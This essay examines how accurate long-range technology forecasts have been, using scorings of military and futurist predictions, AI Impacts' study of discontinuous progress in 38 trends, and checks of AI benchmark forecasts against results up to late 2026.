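The largest scoring began as a project by the Tauri Group, a consultancy, for the US Defense Department. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the group first checked 310 forecasts, then extended the work to 2,279 forecasts extracted from 300 documents. Of these, 2,092 were specific enough to assess, and the analysts managed to check 1,055. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues published findings from the project in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013).

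A forecast counted as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 1990 for 2010 had a horizon of twenty years, so the event had to happen between 2004 and 2016. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those for eleven years or more, even though the rule gave longer-range forecasts more years of leeway.

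Of the nine attributes that Fye and colleagues examined, only the forecasting method and the horizon made a statistically significant difference. Forecasts that extrapolated measured trends were the most accurate overall, but a larger share of the events that experts predicted eventually happened. Fye and colleagues infer that expert judgment is better for predicting whether something will happen, and trend extrapolation for predicting when. They also found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. This counts against the idea that forecasters are habitually too pessimistic about timing, though timing errors can be measured only for events that happened.

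*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), from the US Army Research Laboratory, reported a much more encouraging result. It took 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts in their own fields, giving partial credit for technologies that did some of what was forecast. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors scored 0.95 and those about cyber and electronic warfare 0.94, while forecasts about vehicles and aircraft scored 0.66 and those about direct-fire weapons only 0.50. Albright had found a similar gap between information technology and other fields.

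Much of the difference between 14% and 76% probably comes from how the forecasts were scored. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if, by 2020, anyone in the world had tested a complete system, offered it for sale or used it experimentally. Suppose someone forecast in 1996 that a certain sensor would exist in 2020, and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would score the forecast as correct, but Fye and colleagues would score it as wrong because they required the event to fall within about seven years of 2020.

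Some of the military forecasts were also easy. One was that satellites and radar aircraft such as JSTARS would track enemy forces, which JSTARS had already done in the 1991 Gulf War. But Kott and Perconti made the test harder by removing the forecasters' caveats, turning "X may be possible if research goes well" into "X will be available". They also report a score of 89% when a forecast counts as correct if it named a direction of research that has made significant progress and still attracts investment. A forecast of fusion power would count as correct by that standard. Their conclusion that long-range forecasts can be "quite accurate" therefore holds for whether a military technology will exist by a distant date, but planners can learn little from it about the year the technology will arrive.

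### Asimov, Clarke, Heinlein and the futurists

For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky asked the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions in the nonfiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He wanted forecasters who weren't famous for having been right, and these three were famous for their novels. Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had a stake in whether long-range forecasting works, because he had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and marked each prediction right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". The totals below cover predictions at least thirty years ahead.

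| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out the ambiguous | Share right, counting the ambiguous as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, but wrongly predicted that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road. Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein all predicted technological capabilities better than economic and cultural effects, as had the Americans whose forecasts Wise scored. Asimov got 11 of his 15 clear-cut predictions about capabilities right, compared with 12 of his 37 other clear-cut predictions. Of the predictions that the scorers considered difficult, Clarke got 14 of 24 right and Heinlein got 1 of 17.

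Karnofsky thinks this record is about what a thoughtful person would achieve at anything they tried without much effort. Gavin Leech, who worked on the scoring for Arb, takes much the same view in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (2022), saying that the writers weren't great but weren't terrible either. Karnofsky also distinguishes two complaints that people often confuse. He agrees that past forecasters were overconfident, but thinks they were able to make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right.

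The programmer Dan Luu graded the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and reached a far harsher verdict. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 4 of 59 predictions right, or 7%, although admirers credit him with 86%. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3%, and Patrick Dixon, the most accurate of those Luu could grade, got 10%. Several others were too vague to grade. Luu thinks the futurists did badly because they knew their subjects only superficially, assumed exponential growth would continue forever, and didn't study past mistakes. The software engineer Steve Yegge did better, getting about half of nine predictions right, but Luu admits to having picked the better forecasters from memory. A quick look at famous pessimists suggested that they were no more accurate than the optimists. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, for instance, wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve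 in the 1970s.

Luu also criticizes Karnofsky's scoring, arguing that near misses should count as misses and that some of the statements Arb marked "unambiguously right" aren't predictions. One is a series of questions about whether computers might make professional sport less interesting.

Karnofsky and Luu also disagree about Kurzweil. For a report by Stuart Armstrong on the forum LessWrong, volunteers rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. Armstrong pooled their votes, of which 52% were "false" and 12% "true", and Karnofsky treated these percentages as shares of the predictions. Luu objects that volunteers could choose which predictions to rate, so the pooled votes don't show what share of the predictions came true. If the votes on each prediction are averaged instead, only 3 of the 105 are rated "true". But averaging gives predictions with split votes a middling rating, so it also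 reduces the share of clear failures, from 52% to about 30%.

Luu is right about the larger point. Arb describes most of the predictions as very vague, and most had no date, so Arb usually assigned them the author's average time horizon. A 45% hit rate on predictions like these doesn't mean that a precise, dated forecast has a 45% chance of coming true. But strict marking doesn't explain all of the difference in scores. Luu concedes that the three novelists did several times better than Kurzweil or Kaku even with every ambiguous case counted as wrong. Kurzweil's failed predictions were often specific and dated, such as his claim in 2001 that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year.

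### Vague wording and hindsight

Open Philanthropy had already tried to learn from old forecasts and largely given up. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for studies of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and commissioned a new one from the team behind the Tauri Group's work. He concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from any of them.

Vague wording was the most common problem. One forecast from 1964 was that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. It could have come true in different decades, depending on whether "wide" means thousands of users or billions. Another forecast, of "reliable" weather forecasts by 1988, was also vague. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 was easier to score because it gave a specific number. The actual figure was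 about 370, so the forecast was too high by about 10 parts per million.

Even a clear hit rate is hard to interpret. If half of someone's forecasts come true, the record is good if they gave each a 50% chance but terrible if they gave each 90%, and old forecasters seldom stated a probability. People also rarely tested how hard the questions were by polling ordinary educated people at the time or extending a simple trend line. The Tauri Group compared its forecasts with a theoretical random guess, which six of eight forecasting methods beat, but Muehlhauser doesn't find the comparison convincing. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies of political forecasters avoided most of these problems by giving each question a fixed set of answers, but few forecasts of ten years or more had come due when he reported his results in 2005.

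Scorers also know what happened after a forecast was made, which can affect how they read it. O'Reilly's *The Perils of Prediction* opens with a 1950 vision of people shopping by "picture-phone" in 2000. A scorer who buys groceries on a smartphone may take that phrase to mean online shopping, while a reader in 1950 would have imagined a shop assistant holding goods up to a camera. Hindsight affects judgements of difficulty even more, because a technology that everyone now owns seems to have been inevitable. In 1964 Clarke predicted that within perhaps fifty years a person could do business from Tahiti or Bali as well as from London. Arb's scorers first rated this prediction difficult and later downgraded it to medium, but Karnofsky thinks the first rating was right.

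*Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, by Jonny Spicer, tested whether a language model could do the scoring. OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, extracted and marked the predictions in one newspaper article by Asimov. It found 10 of the 14 predictions that Arb had listed and gave 7 of those the same mark as Arb had. This could make scoring much less work, and Spicer expected better prompts to raise the agreement to about 90%. But Arb's marks could be wrong, and a language model's training data, like a human scorer's knowledge, includes the outcomes.

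### Technologies that never arrived

Stories about expert error leave out the technologies that enthusiasts promised but nobody delivered. Dan Wang read a collection of predictions from *Popular Mechanics*, which in 1951 described a small two-seat helicopter that its owner could land on a lawn and push into the garage. Other issues predicted sawdust flour for cookies and fats made from petroleum. Clarke imagined in 1960 that cheap fusion power would be used to extract metals from seawater, perhaps before the end of the century, but in 2000 no fusion reactor had produced more energy than it consumed. Collections of bad predictions also quote Alex Lewyt, the head of a vacuum-cleaner company, who in 1955 expected nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners within about ten years.

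Few of the things forecast are impossible. Inventors have flown winged cars since before the Second World War, but the cars are expensive and noisy, and the driver needs a pilot's licence. Kay notes that automated grocery stores were technically feasible but that people didn't want them. Chemists could presumably have put sawdust in cookies. A sceptic who said in 1951 that families would never own helicopters would have been right, even though helicopters worked.

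Wang's impression is that most of the magazine's predictions from before 1950 came true and most later ones didn't, apart from those about communications. He warns that the collection is a whimsical picture book. The later predictions have also had less time to come true. He thinks many of the failed predictions depended on energy becoming very cheap, which people in the 1950s expected nuclear power to achieve. If so, those failures are closer to one mistake than to dozens. The successes in computing may likewise share a single cause, the falling cost of electronics. A list of a hundred forecasts therefore provides much less evidence than a hundred independent trials would.

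### Four kinds of case

If experts had judged every proposed technology either possible or impossible by some date, each case would belong in one of four cells.

| | Achieved by the date | Not achieved by the date |
|---|---|---|
| **Judged possible** | Satellite broadcasts to homes; business computers | Human hibernation; undersea colonies; fusion power by 2000 |
| **Judged impossible** | Newcomb's flying machine; Rutherford's atomic power | Perpetual motion; time travel |

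The scorings mostly cover forecasts that something would happen, and a hit rate is the share of those forecasts that came true. Stories about expert error come from cases where experts said something would not happen and it did. Hardly anyone collects cases where they said something would not happen and were right. For example, the French Academy of Sciences announced in 1775 that it would no longer examine perpetual-motion machines, and no one has proved it wrong since.

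Correct rejections are also hard to count. Experts have thousands of them, and an almost perfect record, if every failed perpetual-motion machine is a separate case, but only one if perpetual motion is a single idea. Arb credited Heinlein for predicting that there would be no time travel, which Karnofsky thinks is too obvious to be worth much.

The right-hand column mixes things that will never work with things that are merely late, which is why Albright's judges needed a "not yet" option. Some technologies don't appear in the table at all, because nobody had judged them either way before they arrived. Wang found that the magazine's writers had missed mobile phones, the internet and software as we know it. Kott and Perconti did not count such omissions, which they call perhaps the most profound limitation of their study, since a country can lose a war to a weapon it never thought of.

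### How much an expert's "impossible" should count

When an expert calls something impossible, a forecaster needs to know how often experts say this about things that turn out to be feasible and how often they say it about things that don't. The numbers in the following example are illustrative.

If 200 of 1,000 proposed technologies are feasible within fifty years, a forecaster who hasn't yet heard from an expert gives any one of them a 20% chance. If the expert then calls 10% of the feasible ones and 60% of the infeasible ones impossible, that makes 20 mistaken rejections and 480 correct ones. Of the 500 rejected technologies, 20 are feasible, so a rejection lowers the chance from 20% to 4%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in odds. The prior odds are 1 to 4, and the expert is six times as likely to reject an infeasible technology as a feasible one, so the new odds are 1 to 24. Of the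 500 technologies the expert didn't reject, 180 are feasible, so the lack of a rejection raises the chance to 36%.

If the forecaster reads about Newcomb and Rutherford and decides that experts reject feasible technologies 30% of the time, three times the earlier rate, there are 60 mistaken rejections and still 480 correct ones. A rejected technology then has an 11% chance of being feasible. That is nearly three times the earlier estimate, but the expert's opinion still lowers the chance from 20%. The opinion can be ignored only if experts reject feasible and infeasible ideas equally often, which leaves the chance at 20%. An expert's "impossible" would raise the chance only if experts rejected feasible ideas more often than infeasible ones, and a collection of famous mistakes can't show that, however long it is.

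The scorings can't provide the two rates either, because they contain so few explicit judgements of impossibility. Kott and Perconti's list includes at least four forecasts that something would not be available, all from one book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon. He ruled out laser weapons and electromagnetic guns on ground or air platforms, battery-driven battlefield vehicles, and networks able to distribute imagery on the battlefield. The last forecast was wrong, as live drone video from wars shows. In all four cases he meant only "not by 2020", which is the weakest sense of "impossible", and four cases are too few to establish a rate. Kott and Perconti also mention a study of mental health care in which nine of eighteen forecasts from 1981 were that something would not happen. Thirteen of the eighteen proved right, but a forecast that something won't happen is also a weaker claim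 than a judgement that it can't.

People who write about the future mostly describe what they expect to see, so a better sample of ideas judged unworkable would have to come from elsewhere. Grant reviewers often reject ideas for that reason, and someone could follow those ideas for thirty years to see which worked, but funders rarely publish the reviews.

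## Measured trends: how often technology jumps ahead

Researchers can use performance records to calculate how far a technology moved ahead of its own past, for example by comparing the longest bridge span in 1930 with the longest in 1931. Unlike scored forecasts, these records don't depend on what someone chose to write down or on how a judge reads it decades later. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends, from the heights of buildings to the ratings of chess programs. The group wanted a base rate for sudden jumps in technology because people disagree about whether AI will make one.

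### Converting a jump into years

According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers collected about ninety suggested examples of sudden progress, partly through Facebook, the question site Quora and a cash bounty. They also searched the web for pictures of abrupt graphs. Then they looked for something to measure, which for the cotton gin, a machine that takes the seeds out of cotton, could be the pounds cleaned per worker per day, the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth, or the number of injured workers. They mostly used whichever measure had data, and avoided measures that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. They left about fifty suggestions unfinished or unexamined.

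For each new record, they decided what the trend had been until then. They assumed it was linear or exponential unless the data clearly followed another pattern, and favoured exponential in doubtful cases. They calculated the past rate as the average rate between the first and last points of the stretch they had chosen.

They then converted the new record into years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine now raises it to 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress but arrived in five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. In general, if a measure goes from y₀ to y₁ over t years, the discontinuity is (y₁ − y₀)/r − t for a linear trend that rises by r a year, and ln(y₁/y₀)/g − t for an exponential trend with growth rate g. Because the elapsed time is subtracted, a technology that stands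 still for a century and then makes a century's progress at once has a discontinuity of zero.

AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large. It calls a jump "robust" if a researcher also judged by eye that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to really depart from it. If the old records are noisy, or a century apart, a point far above the trend line isn't very surprising. Another researcher would presumably judge some cases differently, but Grace would be surprised if the list of large robust jumps gained or lost more than three entries.

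### Ten events in 38 trends

Ten events produced a large robust jump in at least one trend.

| Year | Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| 1858 | The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | about 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
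| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | R-7 intercontinental missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
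| 1987 | The first superconductor above 90 K | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Another 53 events produced smaller or less robust jumps. Five, including the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa, produced robust but moderate jumps. The other 48 departed from trends too unclear for Grace to find the jumps remarkable.

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large robust jump. That is at best an upper bound for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that people suspected had jumped. The trends also overlap. Four of the ten events come from three closely related measures of crossing the Atlantic, and the Pyramid of Djoser counts in several measures of height. On the other hand, the researchers followed some trends for only a short period and may have missed jumps outside it, and Grace says they found many jumps where they weren't particularly looking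 for them. Nobody has repeated the exercise on a random sample of trends, which would be more useful to a forecaster.

The annual rate of large robust jumps in a given trend depends on the method of averaging. AI Impacts calculated a rate for each trend separately and found an average of about 0.1% a year. Pooling the years of all the trends gives a lower rate, about 0.02%, because a few trends include thousands of years with hardly any records. Over fifty years, these rates imply a 5% and a 1% chance of such a jump, respectively. I would trust these figures only as orders of magnitude.

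On average, large robust jumps accounted for about 14% of the total progress in a trend, so a performance level picked at random from the range a technology has covered has about a 14% chance of falling inside one. This is far more than 0.1% because jumps are rare in time but each accounts for a lot of progress. A forecaster asking whether a particular level of performance will arrive abruptly, such as a battery good enough for airliners, should start nearer 14% and then go lower, because the choice of trends inflates this figure too.

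### Explosives: 5,600 years or three million

The size of a jump can depend heavily on which trend is measured. An explosive's relative effectiveness is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of it. In Grace's account, the highest value rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons, built less than seven years after the discovery of fission, reached about 4,500.

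The rise from 0.5 to 2 took a thousand years. If growth was exponential, that is one doubling every 500 years, and the roughly 11.1 doublings from 2 to 4,500 would have taken about 5,600 years at the same rate. If growth was linear, the rate was 0.0015 units a year, and the remaining 4,498 units would have taken about three million years.

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about 7,000 years, measured against an exponential trend. Small changes in the inputs can explain the difference from 5,600. If the earlier rise took 1,140 years and the best previous explosive was 1.8 times as effective as TNT, the same calculation gives about 7,000. The page also gives "over three thousand years" for a straight line, or for an exponential that ignores early gunpowder. This is true, but it understates the straight-line figure by a factor of about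 a thousand.

Both curves pass through the same two old points, but they give estimates for the bomb that differ by a factor of more than 500. The figure of 7,000 years therefore depends on the choice of curve as well as on the bomb. That choice doesn't change the bomb's classification, since every estimate is far above a century, but it does change the classification of the *Great Eastern*. That ship weighed about five times as much as any before it, a jump of around 400 years on an exponential trend. However, the size of British warships, used as a proxy for ships generally, had grown more like a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, in this case the late 1860s. On that curve the jump is only 11 or 13 years. The hyperbola fitted the past better but would have been a very poor forecast, because about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship.

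The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of curve. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. An atomic bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it replaced, or $111,000 with a share of the development costs. The comparison is rough, since the TNT figure excludes the rest of a conventional bomb, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in explosive power per dollar. The measure also matters for the first Atlantic telegraph, which took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

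AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because people search hard for improvements and there are many small ones to find. The wider data loosely fit this idea. The 16 trends that tracked a product feature, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. None of the six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job had a large jump.

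### Thresholds, and a jump someone could have predicted

Until 1919, ships were the fastest way across the Atlantic. The Wrights' first aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the record average for an ocean liner in 1909. Grace calculates that if it had been able to cross the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But it could fly only hundreds of feet, and the crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles. Aeroplanes got faster every few years, but the Atlantic record didn't change until one had enough range, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in a modified bomber in 1919. The record jumped in one day to about four times the speed of the best liner, because aeroplanes had been getting gradually faster for sixteen years.

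The missile also had to cross a threshold, and that threshold set a minimum speed. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so it has to go fast to go far. Ignoring air and the curvature of the Earth, a projectile launched at 45 degrees with speed v lands at a distance of v²/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. To travel 1,600 miles, it needs a launch speed of about 5 kilometres per second, which is about 3.6 kilometres per second over the ground, or 7,000 knots. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* gives the previous record for carrying a weapon across the Atlantic as 288 knots, set by a Lockheed Constellation in 1945. Any missile that could make the crossing on such a path was therefore bound to beat the record by hundreds of years of progress, and the R-7 reached about 10,000 knots.

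Grace argues that a forecaster could have predicted this. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aeroplane speeds, and once rockets were fast enough to travel between continents, delivery times had to fall sharply. The V-2 had already reached about 1.6 kilometres per second in 1944, so rockets needed to become about three times as fast. From this, the forecaster could have worked out how big the jump would be and what would trigger it. The date was harder to predict because it depended on whether a government would pay for a large enough rocket.

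A forecaster can look for the same pattern elsewhere by plotting the newcomer separately as well as the overall record, though this won't catch every jump. AI Impacts attributes the size of the nuclear jump to the enormous gap between chemical and nuclear energy, rather than to the critical mass that a chain reaction needs, which people often give as the reason. The Paris Gun, which the Germans used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, fired shells about 25 miles up, when the previous known record was around one mile. Grace guesses that such a gun had been feasible for some time and nobody had thought it worth building.

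### Penicillin and the cotton gin

Some famous inventions hardly show up in the data. AI Impacts expected penicillin to have caused a jump in something, and looked at syphilis because it was one of the drug's main uses. American deaths from the disease between 1916 and 2015 show no jump of even ten years' progress, and neither do recorded cases from 1941. The steepest fall in deaths began slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use. An earlier drug, nicknamed the "magic bullet", seems to have worked about as well in patients who took it, but the treatment was dreadful. Penicillin's advantage was largely that patients could bear it, and no good long data series measures that. The result covers only syphilis, so it doesn't rule out a sudden drop in deaths from other causes, such as infected wounds.

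The best estimate is that Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, which is reputed to have transformed the American South, was 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in cotton cleaned per person per day, but the data are too poor to count the jump as robust. Two obscure gins from 1747 and 1788 each appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of the trend, possibly because records of the machines in between are missing. American cotton production was already growing extremely fast before Whitney's gin and continued on much the same path afterward. People kept using other methods for at least sixty more years.

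Conversely, a huge jump can matter very little. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and lost money for years, until its owners sold it to lay telegraph cable. Forecasters therefore shouldn't assume that an important technology will arrive with a jump, or that a jump will matter much.

### Faster growth after a jump

In 15 of the 38 trends, Grace noticed at least one fairly sharp change in the rate of progress, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. Superconducting temperatures rose by 0.41 K a year before the 1987 material and by 5.7 K a year after it. The air speed record rose by 16 miles per hour a year until a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, broke it in 1956, and by 129 a year afterward. The most extreme change was in explosives. In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, Grace (2015) estimates that, weight for weight, the best weapon was 4,500 times as powerful as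 TNT in 1945 and five million times as powerful in 1960. Explosive power by weight had doubled every five hundred years for a thousand years, then doubled about every eighteen months between 1945 and 1960.

Part of this link comes from the method. Suppose a measure rising by one unit a year speeds up to ten units a year, and records appear every five years. The next record is 50 units higher. At the old rate that progress would have taken 50 years instead of five, so it counts as a 45-year jump even though the measure rose steadily between the two records. AI Impacts usually recognised a new, faster trend only at the third point, so acceleration alone could produce two such jumps in a row.

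Some jumps were not followed by further progress. After the early pyramids, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. Grace calls the link between jumps and fast progress afterwards a quick observation that needs checking. It is still a reason to give continued fast progress more weight after a surprising record than the old trend alone would justify.

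### The AI trends of 2026

The two AI trends in the AI Impacts collection were smooth. Chess programs' ratings never jumped by ten years' worth of progress at once between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the 2012 program that made neural networks famous for recognising images, was not a jump of that size either, though there were only two years of earlier contest results to compare it with. More recent figures are less smooth.

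Developers first train a language model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, to make it better at tasks. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts unseen text after the first stage, so lower is better. Labs usually keep these figures secret, but in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) to argue for shared safety limits based on pretraining loss. The paper puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and reports that a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking mathematics.

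Two days later the evaluation group METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of 13 OpenAI models. The paper fits the models' pretraining loss with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year before that date and 0.156 per year after it, 7.1 times as fast.

Nine months at the new rate lowers the loss by 0.117, which would have taken 5.3 years at the old rate. That is a discontinuity of about four and a half years, short of the ten that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate jump. It looks much more like a change in the growth rate. But ten years is a demanding standard for a field that changes this fast, and building an AI system four years early could matter far more than building a ship forty years early.

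The old rate is also unreliable because it depends heavily on which model the trend starts from. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was 0.08, equal to more than three years of progress at 0.022 a year, though the two models came out within months of each other. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that there was then little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A trend that starts at GPT-4 is therefore nearly flat, and dividing later progress by a rate close to zero can make it look enormous. At 0.003 a year, the progress made in the same nine months would equal nearly forty years of the earlier trend.

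Mowshowitz also passes on a concern about the figures. OpenAI changed how its models split text into pieces when it introduced GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for this. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some of the earlier progress. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen text is small.

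gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, has a more mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president described the model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If that is right, the steep stretch is a backlog clearing, and the fall should slow when the backlog runs out. This is the situation for which AI Impacts subtracts the years of standing still. Loss figures for the models of 2027 should help to settle it.

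Capability scores can rise while pretraining loss stays about the same. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on the index and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage at all. Anyone tracking only loss in 2024 would have missed the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

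Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of the four measures it checked. These measures jumped once when reasoning models appeared, then rose two to three times as fast as before. The fourth, based on a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, perhaps because recent training hasn't focused on the test's conditions, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools. Since the change, Epoch AI's index has risen quickly but in small steps. The record score rose from 144.6 in March 2025 to 158.6 in March 2026, and no single record in between added as much as three points.

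The overall acceleration may combine two separate ones. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist splits the index by company and finds that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. The top score across all companies didn't start rising four times as fast, because each company's rate doubled only once and they took turns in the lead. Anthropic's acceleration could therefore come from the same reinforcement learning gains that OpenAI had a year earlier, rather than from AI starting to speed up its own development.

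The index changed slope in 2024 while loss stayed nearly flat, and in 2026 loss changed slope while the index stayed on trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports one possible explanation from METR, that models differ in how well they use a long output. Loss wouldn't capture this difference because it measures prediction one piece of text at a time. METR says its note was reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

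The choice of trend makes a large difference to a forecast. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. From 0.76, reaching 0.70 would take about five months at the rate since February 2026 and nearly three years at the earlier rate. Neither trend shows which capabilities will appear at that level. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would emerge at which level of loss.

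## Forecasts of AI capabilities checked against results

Some forecasters estimated in advance how likely AI was to gain particular abilities. Their questions had dates and fixed criteria, so a scorer doesn't have to guess what they meant, as Arb often had to when scoring Asimov and Clarke. This makes AI the best recent test of whether informed people underestimate what is feasible.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

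Between June and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast long-term risks to humanity. They were 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts in subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons. The tournament had 172 questions, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* discusses the 38 whose answers were known by mid-2025.

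Four of those answers were about how well AI would do on difficult tests. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to AI doing as well by the summer of 2025 as it did.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
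| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad result came in July 2025, when systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems.

The four results weren't independent, because all of them depended on how fast language models improved. Both groups were badly surprised, but it was closer to one surprise than to four. The chance of all four happening can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% by the superforecasters' figures and 8.6% by the experts'. Treating the results as independent would lower those chances to about 1 in 32,000 and 1 in 500.

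Knowing the subject seems to have helped with these questions, though not with the old American forecasts that Wise scored. But across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Neither group was too cautious about technology in general, since both overestimated how fast green hydrogen would get cheaper and how fast machines would remove carbon dioxide from the air.

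A similar contest had already shown that forecasters could underestimate progress in AI. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt paid a forecasting company, Hypermind, to run a contest on four AI benchmarks. The forecasters expected the best score on MATH to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022, and to about 50% by 2025. Steinhardt found even this surprisingly fast. Google's model Minerva scored 50.3% in June 2022, three years earlier than forecast. On MMLU the forecast was 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. The forecasts were closer for recognising actions in videos (73% forecast, 75.3% achieved) and for resisting deliberately altered images (70.4% forecast, 66.6% achieved). The large errors were therefore about language models. Steinhardt published these results while the institute's tournament was still running.

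More recent forecasts have a mixed record. At the end of 2024, the group AI Digest asked about 400 people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Their median forecasts of benchmark scores were roughly right, but AI companies earned far more than the forecasters expected. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel of 339 experts who answer new questions about once a month. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, math problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each.

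It happened within a year. Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that by early November 2026 OpenAI had released a machine-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Later that month Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. A 60% chance over fifteen years, spread evenly, is about 6% a year. One event that unlikely doesn't discredit a panel, but this is the same kind of miss as in 2022, which was also in mathematics.

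### Simon, Hinton and the self-driving car

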